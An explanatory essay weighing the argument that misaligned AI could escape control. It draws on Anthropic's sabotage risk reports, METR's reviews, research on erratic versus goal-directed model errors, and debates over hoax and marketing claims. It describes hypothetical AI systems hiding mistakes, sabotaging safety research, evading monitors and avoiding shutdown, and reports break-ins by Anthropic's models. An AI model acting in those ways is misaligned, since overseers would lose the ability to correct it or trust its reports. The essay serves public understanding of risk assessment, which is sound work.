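The claim that advanced AI could cause a disaster is hard to test because no such disaster has happened. Developers train an AI system by rewarding it for doing well on tasks, not by writing out its aims, so it may learn something other than what they intended, such as how to look successful. AI researchers call this misalignment. A misaligned system with access to a company's computers might hide mistakes, interfere with safety research or avoid being shut down. It would be much harder to stop if it were more capable than the people supervising it. A loom or a word processor could do none of this, so the argument distinguishes AI from other machines.

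Anthropic publishes assessments of this risk for its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The company kept the "very low" rating in February 2026 and raised it to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

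METR examined the August rating in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

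That finding contradicts the claim that today's models are already close to taking over. But limited capability becomes less reassuring with every new model, and METR's review gives little reason to think that the safeguards are ready for more capable ones.

METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The importance of this is easiest to see with numbers. Let *p* be the probability that a model is misaligned before anyone tests it, and *d* the probability that the tests would catch it if it were. If the tests never raise a false alarm and they find nothing:

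P(misaligned, given that tests found nothing) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose *p*, the probability that a model is misaligned, is 10 percent. Passing tests that catch nine in ten misaligned models would reduce it to about 1 percent. Passing tests that catch only two in ten would reduce it to about 8 percent, so those tests would provide little evidence that the model is aligned.

People who worry about misalignment can misuse this point. They may call a model misaligned if it behaves badly and say it is hiding its aims if it behaves well. Bad behaviour and good behaviour can't both be evidence for the same claim. Weak tests justify only uncertainty and a demand for better ones.

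A serious sceptical case comes from researchers at Anthropic itself. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, describes a paper in which they asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably, which they call a "hot mess". They separated a model's errors into two parts, which for numerical answers add up like this:

average squared error = (average answer − correct answer)² + variance of the answers

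Suppose the correct answer is 100. One model answers 120 every time, and another answers 80 half the time and 120 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 400. The first model is always wrong in the same way, as if it were aiming at the wrong target. The second model's answers average 100, so its error is all scatter.

The researchers found that errors became more scattered as tasks got harder. They predict that AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, an important step in the escape argument fails, because a system must follow a plan for a long time to evade the people watching it.

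Kinne, who writes about AI governance, accepts the measurements but not the conclusion. The method needs questions with known correct answers, so it can't be applied to the open-ended situations where a loss of control would matter. Inconsistent answers on a test also don't show that an agent working for days, with chances to check its work and try again, would be equally erratic. Still, the study is valuable because both sides can use it to decide what to look for. If more capable agents remain erratic on long tasks, people should worry less about escape and more about accidents.

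The break-ins by Anthropic's models show how hard it is to classify a real failure. According to Mowshowitz, the company told Congress that a misconfiguration was a better explanation than misaligned goals, but later retreated from that position. The cause hardly matters to the claim about computer security, since the models got in either way. But it matters a great deal to the claim about control, because a misconfigured test is much easier to fix than a model with misaligned goals.

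The claim that advanced AI could escape control has a mechanism, informed critics and evidence that has changed people's ratings. Its weakest point is that current tests can neither confirm it nor rule it out. The case is still strong enough to justify outside reviews, better tests and limits on what companies let their models do unsupervised. More drastic measures, such as halting development, need a further argument that they would work and that the risk is large enough to justify them. Avoiding chatbots for everyday tasks, such as finding recipes, would not reduce the risk.

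### A warning that fails

In 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots in a panic after they invented a secret language. Some presented this as a sign that humans were losing control of AI. The chatbots were practising negotiation by dividing up imaginary hats, balls and books. Facebook's researchers had rewarded them for good deals but not for sticking to English, and the chatbots drifted into repetitive phrases. The researchers changed the training because they wanted chatbots that could negotiate with people.

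The frightening version of the story included no mechanism by which odd phrases about hats could lead to harm. Nothing in it was specific to intelligence, since any two badly designed programs can exchange messages that people can't read. Informed critics gave an explanation that removed the only evidence, but the story kept circulating unchanged. It also left readers with no sensible response except to be afraid.

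The story's failure means that these chatbots gave no reason to think AI will escape control, but it doesn't show that AI will stay under control. Anyone who expected AI to escape control only because of them should have dropped the belief, while anyone with other reasons should have kept those and stopped telling the story.

### Are the warnings a hoax or marketing?

President Trump and others have called warnings about AI a hoax. Others say that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. These accusations differ because a hoax requires people to spread a claim they know is false, while a company can use a real danger to market its products, as makers of burglar alarms do.

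The Blaze calls the worries of Anthropic's staff "manufactured" and questions METR's independence. It points out that METR grew out of an organisation led by a former housemate of Anthropic's chief executive, and that several METR staff have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These ties are a fair reason to check METR's work, but rejecting its findings because of them would be the genetic fallacy. METR has also criticised Anthropic. In May 2026, it reviewed the company's argument that the risk from automated AI research was low and found that the evidence did not adequately support it (METR, 2026).

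Private messages in which executives admitted that they didn't believe their own warnings would be good evidence of a hoax. It would be good evidence of marketing if outsiders could never confirm the warnings, or if companies made stronger warnings before a product launch and stopped whenever acting on them would cost money.

AI companies have a mixed record of giving up business because of the dangers they warn about. Anthropic lost customers by delaying the sale of Mythos, although the delay also brought publicity. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2, a much weaker model that turned out to be harmless. Mowshowitz argues that a false claim about Mythos would have backfired quickly, because large technology and security firms were using the model and would have noticed. But critics point out that Anthropic has dropped a commitment to slow down on its own if it couldn't show that its models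 were safe enough. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons were off for eleven months, affecting 133 million chats with contractors. That looks careless for a company that says it takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that the company is wrong about the danger.

Some people have given up their jobs to warn about AI. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz describes the resignation of David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and left saying that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. By Mowshowitz's account, Robinson isn't especially worried about extinction. His warning is hard to explain as marketing because it makes his former employer look bad. Marketing also doesn't easily explain why a large minority of AI researchers in a 2023 survey, many of them outside the leading companies, saw a serious chance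 of catastrophe.

A company's claim should count for little if the company would make it whether or not it was true. The figures on young workers come from payroll records and government surveys, which AI companies don't control, and outsiders can check a software flaw themselves. Of the three claims, loss of control is the hardest to check, because much of the evidence stays inside the companies. If Anthropic were inflating the danger to impress customers, someone who saw its private evidence should have been less worried. But examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
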